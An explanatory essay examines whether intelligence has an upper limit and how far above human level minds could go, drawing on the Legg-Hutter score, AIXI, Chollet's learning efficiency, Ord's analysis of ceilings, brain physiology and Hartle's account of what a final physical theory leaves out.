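# Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and what would a unified theory of physics let minds know?

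## What is meant by a ceiling on intelligence and by a final theory

Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers ask how far above the human level intelligence can go. Physicists ask how much anyone would know about the world if they had its complete fundamental laws. Answering either question requires considering the other, because even the best possible mind may not know something that the laws leave out, and a mind that has the complete laws can do little with them if it cannot work out what follows.

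In the early nineteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence subject to neither limit. It knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and he concluded that to it "nothing would be uncertain". The physicist James Hartle quotes the passage in *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe* and asks what remains of it in modern physics. His *Essays* (2018) give three reasons why scientific knowledge has limits: physical theories predict only the regularities of experience and not every detail, some predictions need intractable computation, and induction and testing are themselves limited. More intelligence would push back the computational limit and would probably help with designing tests, but it would not help with details that the theories do not predict.

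### Capability and learning efficiency

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations, while the adult can do far more and makes fewer mistakes. The psychologist Raymond Cattell had already separated "fluid" intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, from "crystallized" intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up.

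Researchers make the same distinction for machines. Capability is how well a system performs across tasks, and learning efficiency is how much skill it gains per unit of data, prior knowledge and computation.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that AI research should aim for learning efficiency rather than skill at particular tasks. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how much the new situations differ from the old. He worries that, with unlimited training data or enough hand-coded knowledge, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a chosen task without making it able to handle a different one. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, but we can't infer the same about a strong chess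 program. Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition, and it is the wrong one for many purposes. For example, someone who wants a new drug cares whether the system can design it, regardless of how many papers it had to read first.

Capability and learning efficiency can also have different ceilings. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is the ceiling on capability, and many programs reach it, though one may have needed a thousand times as many practice games as another. A learner that drew every possible lesson from each observation would be at the ceiling on learning efficiency, but could still become more capable by observing more.

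### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter tried to turn intelligence into a single number. They boiled down dozens of existing definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then made each part of the phrase exact. In their setting an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In a coin-guessing game, for example, the action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is the money won. The score is

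$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score;
- $\mu$ is one environment, which includes a task because it determines when rewards arrive;
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
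- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, at most 1.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with every extra bit of description, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 30-bit environment about a billionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, which implies that an agent that does not know which world it is in should consider simple worlds more likely than complicated ones.

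Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it earns a high reward in one environment of small weight and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude learner that tallies which actions have earned rewards in which situations scores higher. An agent that learns slowly loses score because it misses rewards, but the amount of computation it uses doesn't affect its score. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly, gets the highest possible score.

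No agent can score above 1, because the rewards in each environment add up to at most 1 and so do the weights. This limit does not show how high people would score, and Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well a human would do outside very simple environments.

No one can simply measure this score either, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. A deeper problem is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the computer, or reference machine, that runs it. Switching machines changes the length by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, enough to reorder the agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity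 above 100 bits, yet performance on those below 100 decides almost the whole score, so a system could become vastly better at complicated tasks with little change in its score.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose writers include Legg and Hutter, therefore does not use the score literally. It adopts only the idea that intelligence forms a continuum with a definable end. It also notes that a fair comparison would match AIXI against an AI system's design and training method together, since AIXI is a learning algorithm and a finished model has already done its learning. The score helps in reasoning about the top of the scale but is nearly useless for measuring how far below it any mind is.

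### Why the choice of scale matters

Even if people agreed on what to measure, they would still have to choose units, and that choice can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates this with chess programs, which have improved at a roughly linear rate in Elo points. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. With the usual constants, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore grows exponentially in strength, multiplying its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year and by 100 in eight years.

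Changing the scale of a graph can remove a ceiling as well as bend the line. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right fails once in a hundred tasks on average. At 99.9 per cent it fails once in a thousand, and as the success rate approaches its ceiling of 100 per cent, the average run between failures grows without limit.

Ord sees the same risk in the "time horizon", a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR that rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in hours of human work. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but other systems might still solve much harder problems or need far less computation.

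He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Elo points and winning odds are similar. Run length and success rate are not, because success rate can't exceed 100%, so a curve may appear to have no ceiling only because of its units. Changing the units doesn't change which of two systems does better at a given task, or whether anything could do better still. It can change the ratio between their scores, so "ten times as intelligent as a human" is meaningless without a stated scale.

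### Six kinds of ceiling

A rising curve of AI ability could level off for quite different reasons, and Ord lists six.

| Ceiling | What imposes it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner must do experiments to gain knowledge, can lose an unbalanced game, and may face intractable predictions about chaotic systems or other agents |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best hardware and algorithms still need matter and energy. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and growth beyond it is slow |
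| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may make far worse use of its computation than some other method would |
| Training data | Existing data lack much information about some domains, especially context and things people cannot put into words |
| Earlier stalls | Weaknesses in the starting system may halt progress before any other ceiling matters |

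Only the ceiling on intelligence itself applies to every mind everywhere. A civilisation can raise the resource ceiling by gathering more matter and energy, and inventors can raise the hardware and algorithm ceilings. The data ceiling on capability depends on learning efficiency, since a system that learns more from each example needs fewer examples.

People who write about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors, sometimes assume that it would end only at the limits of intelligence, so they picture the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. Ord objects that an explosion might stop well below those limits, and that two explosions might stop at different levels. Conversely, if today's training methods stopped yielding gains, that would be evidence about algorithms or data, but only very weak evidence about how intelligent a mind can be. A proof that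 no mind can solve some problem also does not show that humans are anywhere near the limit.

### Laws, constants and the state of the world

A final theory, or "theory of everything", is a single correct set of fundamental physical laws that hold for all physical systems, in Hartle's words, "without exception, without qualification, and without approximation". He gives the example of a cat, a cannonball and an economics textbook, which all fall with the same acceleration if only gravity acts on them. That law applies to all three but explains very little about cats or economics. Physicists do not yet have a final theory. They use general relativity for gravity and the Standard Model of particle physics for matter and the other three forces.

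Laws alone predict nothing. Newton's laws do not give the path of a tennis ball until someone adds where it started, in which direction and how fast. Quantum mechanics has the same structure, which shows in its basic equation of motion, the Schrödinger equation:

$$i\hbar \frac{d\Psi(t)}{dt} = H\,\Psi(t)$$

Here $\Psi(t)$ is the state of the system at time $t$, and $H$ contains the law by which the state changes. The equation's constants are $\hbar$, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and fixed numbers inside $H$, such as particle masses and the strengths of forces. To predict anything, a physicist also needs the state at some moment, such as $\Psi(0)$.

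In *Fundamental constants*, Uzan (2024) defines the fundamental constants of a theory as the smallest set of parameters that the theory cannot explain, so physicists can only measure them. He counts 22 in today's physics, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, and at least seven more if the Standard Model is extended to give neutrinos mass. A more unified theory could shorten the list by deriving several force strengths from one. Uzan cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's point that a fundamental constant is impossible to calculate because nobody knows anything more basic to calculate it from, whereas the viscosity of water is hard to calculate because the calculation is complicated.

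Hartle writes in *The State of the Universe*, "No state, no predictions." Whatever probabilities you choose for a set of possible outcomes, some quantum state will reproduce them, so a dynamical law is compatible with anything if the state can be arbitrary. He therefore counts a law for the universe's initial state as part of the final theory, a wider use of the term than one covering only the dynamical laws. He leaves open whether one principle might fix both the dynamical laws and the initial state, and whether some apparent constants depend on the state and vary from place to place.

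The boundary has moved before. *A Long View of Particle Physics* (2012) gives the example of the chemical elements. Which elements can exist was once a brute fact, but it now follows from the Standard Model.

### Derived knowledge

Most of what people want to know is about things made of the fundamental constituents, such as cells, brains and economies. Such knowledge is derived knowledge, whether or not anyone has derived it from the laws.

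In chemistry, the derivation works extremely well for the hydrogen molecule, which consists of two protons and two electrons. *Benchmarking theory with an improved measurement of the ionization and dissociation energies* (Hölsch, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) reports that splitting the molecule into two atoms takes 35,999.582834 inverse centimetres (a unit of energy used in spectroscopy), as measured with lasers. *Nonadiabatic QED Correction to the Dissociation Energy of the Hydrogen Molecule* (Puchalski and colleagues, 2018) gives a value of 35,999.582820, calculated from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles. The two values differ by about four parts in ten billion, which is within the stated uncertainties.

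Physicists have worked on the calculation for more than a century, even though hydrogen is the simplest molecule. Theory and measurement also seemed to agree in 2009, but theorists later found that they had underestimated one of the effects and that the match was an accident.

The genetic code is a harder case. Cells read genes in three-letter words, and the code is the table that matches each of the 64 possible words to one of twenty amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or to a stop signal. *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* puts the number of possible tables at about 10<sup>84</sup>. Nearly all life uses the same one. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that the code was a "frozen accident" because, once a cell's proteins depended on the table, changing any entry would have altered many proteins at once. Organisms engineered with altered codes survive, though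 they are less fit than before, so the laws of physics evidently permit other tables.

Biologists do not yet know how much of the table is due to chance. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (2017) describes striking patterns in it, such as words falling into groups of two or four, and chemistry may explain some of these patterns. Biologists had worked out the table by 1965 from experiments on living things, not by calculating it from physics. If much of it is due to chance, a calculation from the laws and constants alone would give a range of workable codes. Only the history of life on Earth, which belongs to the state of the world, would determine which one is in use.

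## The case that human intelligence is far below the maximum

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good thought such a machine could design even better ones and an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. His definition assumes that something could be more intelligent than the cleverest human, and later writers have tried to show that this is possible.

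In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sees "great visible headroom" above the human level, partly because most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) finds no good argument that humans are near the top even of what biology could produce. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. Someone could accept this and still doubt Good's view, because a million copies of a good engineer might outperform any company even though no copy is cleverer than the original.

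### The threshold for civilisation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that humans filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were the best possible fit for it.

Technically Exists' blog post *How intelligent are we?* argues that people living in a young civilisation should expect to have brains only just good enough to have started one. Evolution took about 50 million years and major structural changes to get from the brains of rat-like animals to those of chimps, but only about 5 million years and minor changes to get from chimp brains to human ones. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago. If intelligence was rising slowly, and civilisation began as soon as it was high enough, evolution has had too little time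 since then to add much.

Population genetics supports the claim about speed. Yudkowsky gives the standard results that a mutation raising fitness by a fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of $N$ individuals, and takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations if it does. With a 3 per cent advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is about 6 per cent and the spread takes about 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, nearly twice as long as people have farmed. Stronger selection works faster, and Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after farming began, though much of that change may involve traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat.

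The weak point is the assumption that civilisation began as soon as brains allowed it. *Homo sapiens* had existed for roughly 100,000 years or more when farming started, and *How minimal is our intelligence?* questions how much the timing depended on intelligence. Farming also needs suitable plants, a steady climate and enough people living close together. People in several regions took it up independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Separate populations are unlikely to have all crossed the same threshold of intelligence in such a short time, so a change of climate is a better explanation.

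Brains may also have stopped growing well before then. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. If intelligence levelled off long before the first farms, humans could be comfortably above the minimum needed for civilisation. This objection weakens the threshold argument, but it doesn't show that humans are near a ceiling. Evolution stops adding intelligence when the benefits no longer outweigh the extra food and dangerous births it requires, and that point could be far below the highest level possible. Even if the threshold argument is sound, it only locates the minimum. It would be odd for the minimum and the maximum to coincide, but the argument doesn't show how far apart they are.

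### The limits of brains

Nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second, and a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, according to Shortform's summary of Bostrom's book. Electronic signals can approach the speed of light, about 2.5 million times faster than nerve signals, and ordinary processors run at billions of cycles a second. In a passage on organism.earth, Good had already guessed that computers had a million-fold advantage in pulse rate, although he still gave humans the advantage in imagination.

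In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the science writer Douglas Fox examined whether evolution could have built a much better brain out of neurons. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight and already uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Making it bigger adds less intelligence than one might expect. A cow's brain is over 100 times as large as a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter.

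In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which lie further apart and need longer axons, the fibres that carry their signals. Longer axons delay the signals unless they are also thicker, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes the signal only about 40 per cent faster. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the volume in larger brains.

Primates avoid some of this because most of their neurons are hardly any larger in species with bigger brains. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons, while in rodents a doubling of brain mass adds only 60 per cent more. Fox puts the human brain at 100 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, and a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have that many.

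Shrinking the neurons creates a different problem, because smaller neurons misfire more often. Neurons make their electrical pulses with ion channels, tiny valves in the cell's surface that heat alone can open or shut. A neuron stays reliable only because many channels act together, and a thinner axon has room for fewer. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second already, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Stiffer channels would misfire less but take more energy to open. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

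Yudkowsky takes human evolution as evidence that the benefits of extra thinking had not diminished much between apes and humans. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking brought little benefit, the animal's descendants would save the energy and have smaller brains. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. He admits that competition for mates could have inflated the reward for being slightly smarter than a rival, in which case the growth is weaker evidence of how useful the extra intelligence was. The argument also covers only the period in which brains were growing.

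These two bodies of evidence are compatible. Fox describes the brain's material, while Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and chimps to better algorithms, meaning the way the brain uses its neurons. Human neurons could be close to the best that cells allow while the algorithms running on them are still poor. A mind built from other materials would not be limited by leaky ion channels or the size of the birth canal.

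### Copying, speeding up and merging minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with more computing power. Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as one that does what a human mind can do, only much faster. The EA Forum describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outstrip any existing system across many general domains. Its *Quality superintelligence* defines the third form as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The table matches each advantage with the form it supports most directly.

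| Advantage | What it allows | Form it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or along more lines at once | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding far more in mind than a person can | Quality |
| Independence from one machine | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, even while running | Speed |
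| Exact copying | Duplicating a system with everything it has learned, pausing it, or restoring it from a backup | Collective |
| Sharing experience | Training many copies on what one copy went through | Collective |

AI systems can be copied exactly, which frees them from a major human limitation. A surgeon trains for well over a decade and retires a few decades later, and her successor has to start from the beginning. Developers can train an AI system once and then run as many copies as their computers can support.

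The number of copies could become enormous. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10. Ten years of tenfold yearly growth would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough to run more copies than there are people for each copy running today. They stress that all three factors are uncertain and may not last. They set a correspondingly high bar for superintelligence, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology.

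Speeding up a mind may improve its decisions only up to a point. Hutter points out that if a mind and all its surroundings speed up together, nothing changes for the mind. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better. But from its perspective, new information arrives more slowly, and there may be a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that faster thinking does not shorten experiments on organisms, economies or the weather, unless someone can simulate these systems precisely enough. Yudkowsky also expects less from speed than from better algorithms, noting that Earth's dominant species does not have the fastest neurons.

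Adding more minds also has limits. Garry Kasparov once won a chess match against "the World", a large crowd that chose its moves together. Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is. Yudkowsky replies that groups of people probably combine their abilities less efficiently than machines would. That seems right for copies of a machine mind that can directly exchange what they have learned, but it doesn't show that a crowd of them would have an idea that none could have alone.

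Neil Lawrence, a researcher cited by Genewein and colleagues, doubts that high bandwidth is wholly an advantage. He argues that humans have to form deep models and abstractions because they can take in and give out very little information compared with what they process internally. A machine that can absorb everything might never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

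The list makes a strong case for speed and collective superintelligence. Its case for quality superintelligence is weaker, because only memory is directly relevant and any other improvement would have to come from better algorithms that nobody has yet described.

### Unused genetic variation

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that much higher intelligence is possible even within human biology. Thousands of genetic differences each affect intelligence slightly, and everyone who has ever lived has carried a mixture of helpful and unhelpful versions.

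A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the genome has 10,000 such places, and at each one a person is equally likely to gain or lose one point. The average total is zero. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the number of places, or 100 points, so almost everyone falls within a few hundred points of the average. Someone with the helpful version everywhere would score 10,000, which is 100 standard deviations above average. The chance of this happening naturally is one in $2^{10{,}000}$.

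The calculation assumes that effects are additive, meaning that each version contributes the same amount whatever other versions a person has. Additive models often work well within the normal range of a trait, and breeders selecting maize for oil content have raised or lowered that content far outside the range of the plants they started with. Intelligence might also move some distance beyond its present range.

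The benefits of helpful gene variants are very unlikely to keep adding up over 100 standard deviations. If many of these variants work by enlarging the brain or making its neurons more active, the extra energy use, heat and difficult births add up too. Two variants might also do the same job, so that having both adds little. And IQ scores only rank people against one another, so a result that far from the average would be meaningless on any existing test.

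A further difficulty is that many of the unhelpful gene versions may be like broken parts in a machine. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains that new harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation and selection removes them slowly. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. Someone with no broken parts would have a human brain in perfect working order, and might well be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. But that would still leave open how much better the design itself could get, which is what the 100 standard deviations appear to measure.

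### AIXI and the top of one scale

The arguments so far suggest that there is something above humans. AIXI shows that, on the Legg-Hutter score, there is also a top. At every turn AIXI goes through the same steps:

1. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and starts by giving each the weight $2^{-K}$ that it has in the Legg-Hutter score.
2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment would have produced everything observed so far.
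3. It considers every possible plan, including what to do after each possible future observation, and works out the average reward the plan would earn across all the environments, using the new weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and returns to step 2.

In a coin-guessing game, the rule "always heads" might take 3 bits to describe, while "two heads, then a tail, repeating" might take 6. AIXI would start out treating the 3-bit rule as eight times as likely. Two heads in a row would leave that ratio unchanged, because both rules predict them. A tail on the third toss would rule out "always heads".

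AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. If a lever's effect is uncertain and finding it out would probably increase later reward, the best plan includes pulling the lever. AIXI stops exploring once its predictions are sufficiently certain.

In symbols, after a history $h$ AIXI follows the plan

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in E} w_{\mu}(h)\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}(h), \qquad w_{\mu}(h) \propto 2^{-K(\mu)}\, P_{\mu}(h)$$

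where

- $w_{\mu}(h)$ is the current weight of environment $\mu$;
- $P_{\mu}(h)$ is the probability that $\mu$ would have answered the agent's actions with the observations and rewards in $h$;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}(h)$ is the reward that plan $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$ from now on.

Before the first turn there is no history, so every $P_{\mu}$ equals 1 and the sum equals the Legg-Hutter score up to a constant factor. Of all possible plans, AIXI picks the one that makes this sum largest, so no other agent can score higher.

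The proof also needs a time horizon or a rule for discounting distant rewards. Without one, there might be no best plan. For example, if a game gives a reward of $1 - 1/n$ to a player who stops at turn $n$, waiting one more turn always increases the reward, but a player who waits forever gets nothing.

AIXI is optimal only on average, so a specialist may beat it in a particular environment, just as someone who guesses the winning lottery number does better than someone who sensibly didn't play. Its way of learning also makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments, so it sets a ceiling on learning efficiency if we count only the observations needed and ignore computation.

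Ignoring computation is a big concession, since no computer can run AIXI exactly. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. AIXI also cannot include itself among the environments it considers, because it considers only computable ones and is not computable itself. The basic theory therefore describes a mind that is not part of its world, a problem that recent extensions try to fix. The ceiling for any mind we could build must be below AIXI's score, but the theory does not specify how far below.

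### Hutter's doubt about the distance

The existence of a maximum doesn't show that humans are far below it. Hutter, who invented AIXI, took this point seriously in 2012. He compared noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly, with chess, where a perfect strategy exists but searching every line of play to the end is infeasible. In a world of only chess, players could keep getting closer to the ceiling without reaching it. Those near the top would differ mostly in speed and in how much information they had, and only slightly in skill.

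He then asks whether people might already be near the top of the Legg-Hutter scale. Behaviour that looks irrational often turns out to be sensible once someone identifies its goal. He writes that perhaps humans are "already near-optimal goal achievers", and adds, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." In that case, a machine with vast computing power but human-like senses and hands would be more intelligent than people, but they could still understand it.

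His reasons for doubting it are informal. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no reason for the sequence to end with humans. He also warns that a small gap in score could have large effects. Among nearly perfect competitors, a tiny advantage could decide who survives, as a split second can decide a race.

People could be well adapted to human life and still score far below the maximum on the Legg-Hutter measure, which covers every computable task. Hutter's examples of rationality concern choices suited to a person's goals and circumstances, but people do badly at many simple computable tasks, such as remembering a list of a thousand digits. Still, nobody has computed a human's score, so the possibility that humans are near the maximum is hard to dismiss.

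### How wide is the human range?

In Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left-hand end, and imagines a planet-sized computer at the right-hand end. The village idiot and Einstein are almost on the same spot. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with at most minor genetic differences between them, and both differ far more from a chimp in design. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

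AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, comes closer to Hofstadter's view. In one year's Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, which implies odds of 100,000 to 1 in the champion's favor.

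The history of AI also gives some support to the view that human ability spans a wide range. Chess programs took about forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800 rating points, and go programs took about twenty-five years to cover most of the range of human skill. If the difference between a weak player and a champion were trivial, the programs would probably have crossed it quickly. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its cases are board games, that training may account for much of the gap between people, and that general intelligence may behave differently.

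Yudkowsky and AI Impacts are partly measuring different things, since he compares brain designs and AI Impacts compares results. A small change in design can produce a large change in results. The fastest and slowest runners, for example, have bodies of nearly identical design. Harmful mutations could make people differ widely in ability whether or not the most able are hard to improve on, so AI Impacts concludes that the range of human ability alone is weak evidence of how quickly AI will progress.

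The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), finds that explanation incomplete. Mutations may explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person looks much greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. Mice can't play chess, as he notes, so chess ratings can't be used to compare the two gaps. A task that people find hard may also exaggerate the differences among them, because beginners start near zero.

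None of this shows where the ceiling is, and AI Impacts expressly leaves aside how far intelligence could extend above humans. The width of the human range has more to do with how much warning people would get. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* connects it to the time between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human existence. If the range is narrow, a system might quickly go from mediocre to better than everyone, but if it is as wide as it was in chess, people could have decades to adjust. AI Impacts notes, however, that the time AI took to cross the human range in the past would be a poor guide if AI systems began to improve themselves.

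## The case that humans are already near a limit

Several researchers think people are already close to a limit, but they make two different claims that people often confuse. The first is that there is a best possible way to learn from experience, and humans may be close to it. The second is that chance and slow experiments may soon stop extra intelligence from achieving anything more. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, people might miss most of what each observation could teach them and still forecast elections about as well as anyone ever will.

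### The best possible learner

Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency comes with a formula. Leaving out some details, it is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\, w_T \cdot \frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T} \,\right]$$

where

- $T$ is a task from some chosen range, and $w_T$ is the value placed on being good at it;
- $G_T$ is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution the learner must work out beyond what its training examples provide;
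- $P_T$ is how much of the solution the learner's built-in knowledge already supplies;
- $E_T$ is how much relevant information the learner takes in during training.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard on a task with $w = 1$, $G = 0.6$ and $P = 0.1$. If one needs $E = 0.2$ to get there and the other $E = 0.5$, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1.

Every learner needs some minimum amount of training, because nobody can get more information from an example than it contains. If a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, and each example rules out at most half of those remaining, even a perfect learner needs ten examples to be sure of the rule. A learner that needs 1,000 examples could therefore become a hundred times more efficient, but one that needs 12 could do with only two fewer.

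Chollet applied this idea to humans in a later post, which Alex Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder", whereas people imagine making a tower taller. At some point the ball is so round that any improvement is marginal. In Towell's account, Chollet thinks human intelligence is already near that point. Machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but Chollet treats these as separate from intelligence and thinks people can get most of the benefit from external tools.

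Towell accepts that learning efficiency has an optimum and that humans are close to it, but he denies that this makes human intelligence nearly optimal in general. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well, so one that does better on some problems must do worse on others. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, which forces them to simplify. Towell thinks this suited the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool, but makes people far from optimal on other kinds of problems.

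The theorem can't support that much. It gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of those are patternless noise that no one could learn. Our world has regularities, so one learner can beat another on every problem that comes up. Chollet used the same theorem in an earlier essay against an intelligence explosion. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader's notes on that essay, concludes that "there is no general intelligence". That doesn't follow either, if "general" means good at the problems our world contains.

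Towell's argument about working memory is better. A notebook can store any number of facts, but its owner can still think about only a few of them together. If 500 quantities interact, there are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose seven of them, and someone who examined every group of seven could still miss a pattern that involves eight. For example, suppose eight coins fall at random except that the number of heads is always even. Any seven of them look random, and the pattern appears only when all eight are examined together.

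Still, anyone who suspects this pattern can check it by going along the row with a pencil and switching between "even" and "odd" at each head. So notes help a mind more than Towell allows, if it knows what to look for. A small working memory mainly makes the pattern hard to find.

His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Thousands of parts of a protein can affect one another at once, and biologists with supercomputers had tried for decades to predict the shapes and failed. AlphaFold learned to do it from well over 100,000 known structures. No unaided human can do this, but that is compatible with Chollet's claim, because AlphaFold may have learned less from each structure than a perfect learner would.

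### How round is the ball?

The evidence that Towell grants to Chollet comes from ARC, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. People scored about 85 per cent, and AI systems scored much lower. That comparison is out of date, and it could never have settled whether humans are near a limit, because people could learn far better than those systems and still be far worse than the best possible learner.

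A better test would use a small artificial world in which researchers can calculate how a perfect learner would do. With the 1,024 rules, they could count how many examples people need beyond ten. Prior knowledge would make the results hard to interpret. Someone who solves an ARC puzzle after three examples already knows about objects, symmetry and counting. Chollet's formula represents this knowledge as $P$, but nobody knows how to measure it for a human brain. People will look very bad at learning if the rules seem unnatural to them, and nearly perfect if the rules happen to suit human expectations. In the second case, they might even beat a "perfect" learner that starts by treating all the rules as equally likely.

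Towell names Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, as the theoretical optimum. Solomonoff induction can't provide the missing measurement, for the same reasons that nobody can measure a Legg-Hutter score.

Researchers could also compare people with machines that have no more built-in knowledge or experience than a person has. If such a machine learned unfamiliar skills from half as many examples as a person needs, humans would not be near the optimum. If machines with very different designs all stopped improving at about the human level, that would be some evidence for Chollet's view. Today's large language models can't settle the question because they have read far more than any person could.

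Even if Chollet is right about humans, a machine that learned no more efficiently than they do could still overtake them through greater experience, speed or numbers. Human tools and institutions supply part of this advantage, as Chollet would point out, but they can't give one person the experience of a thousand careers.

### Irreducible error

The best-known defence of the claim about results is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can surpass people by as much as it has in chess. In many other tasks, they think randomness in the phenomenon itself causes a high "irreducible error", and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

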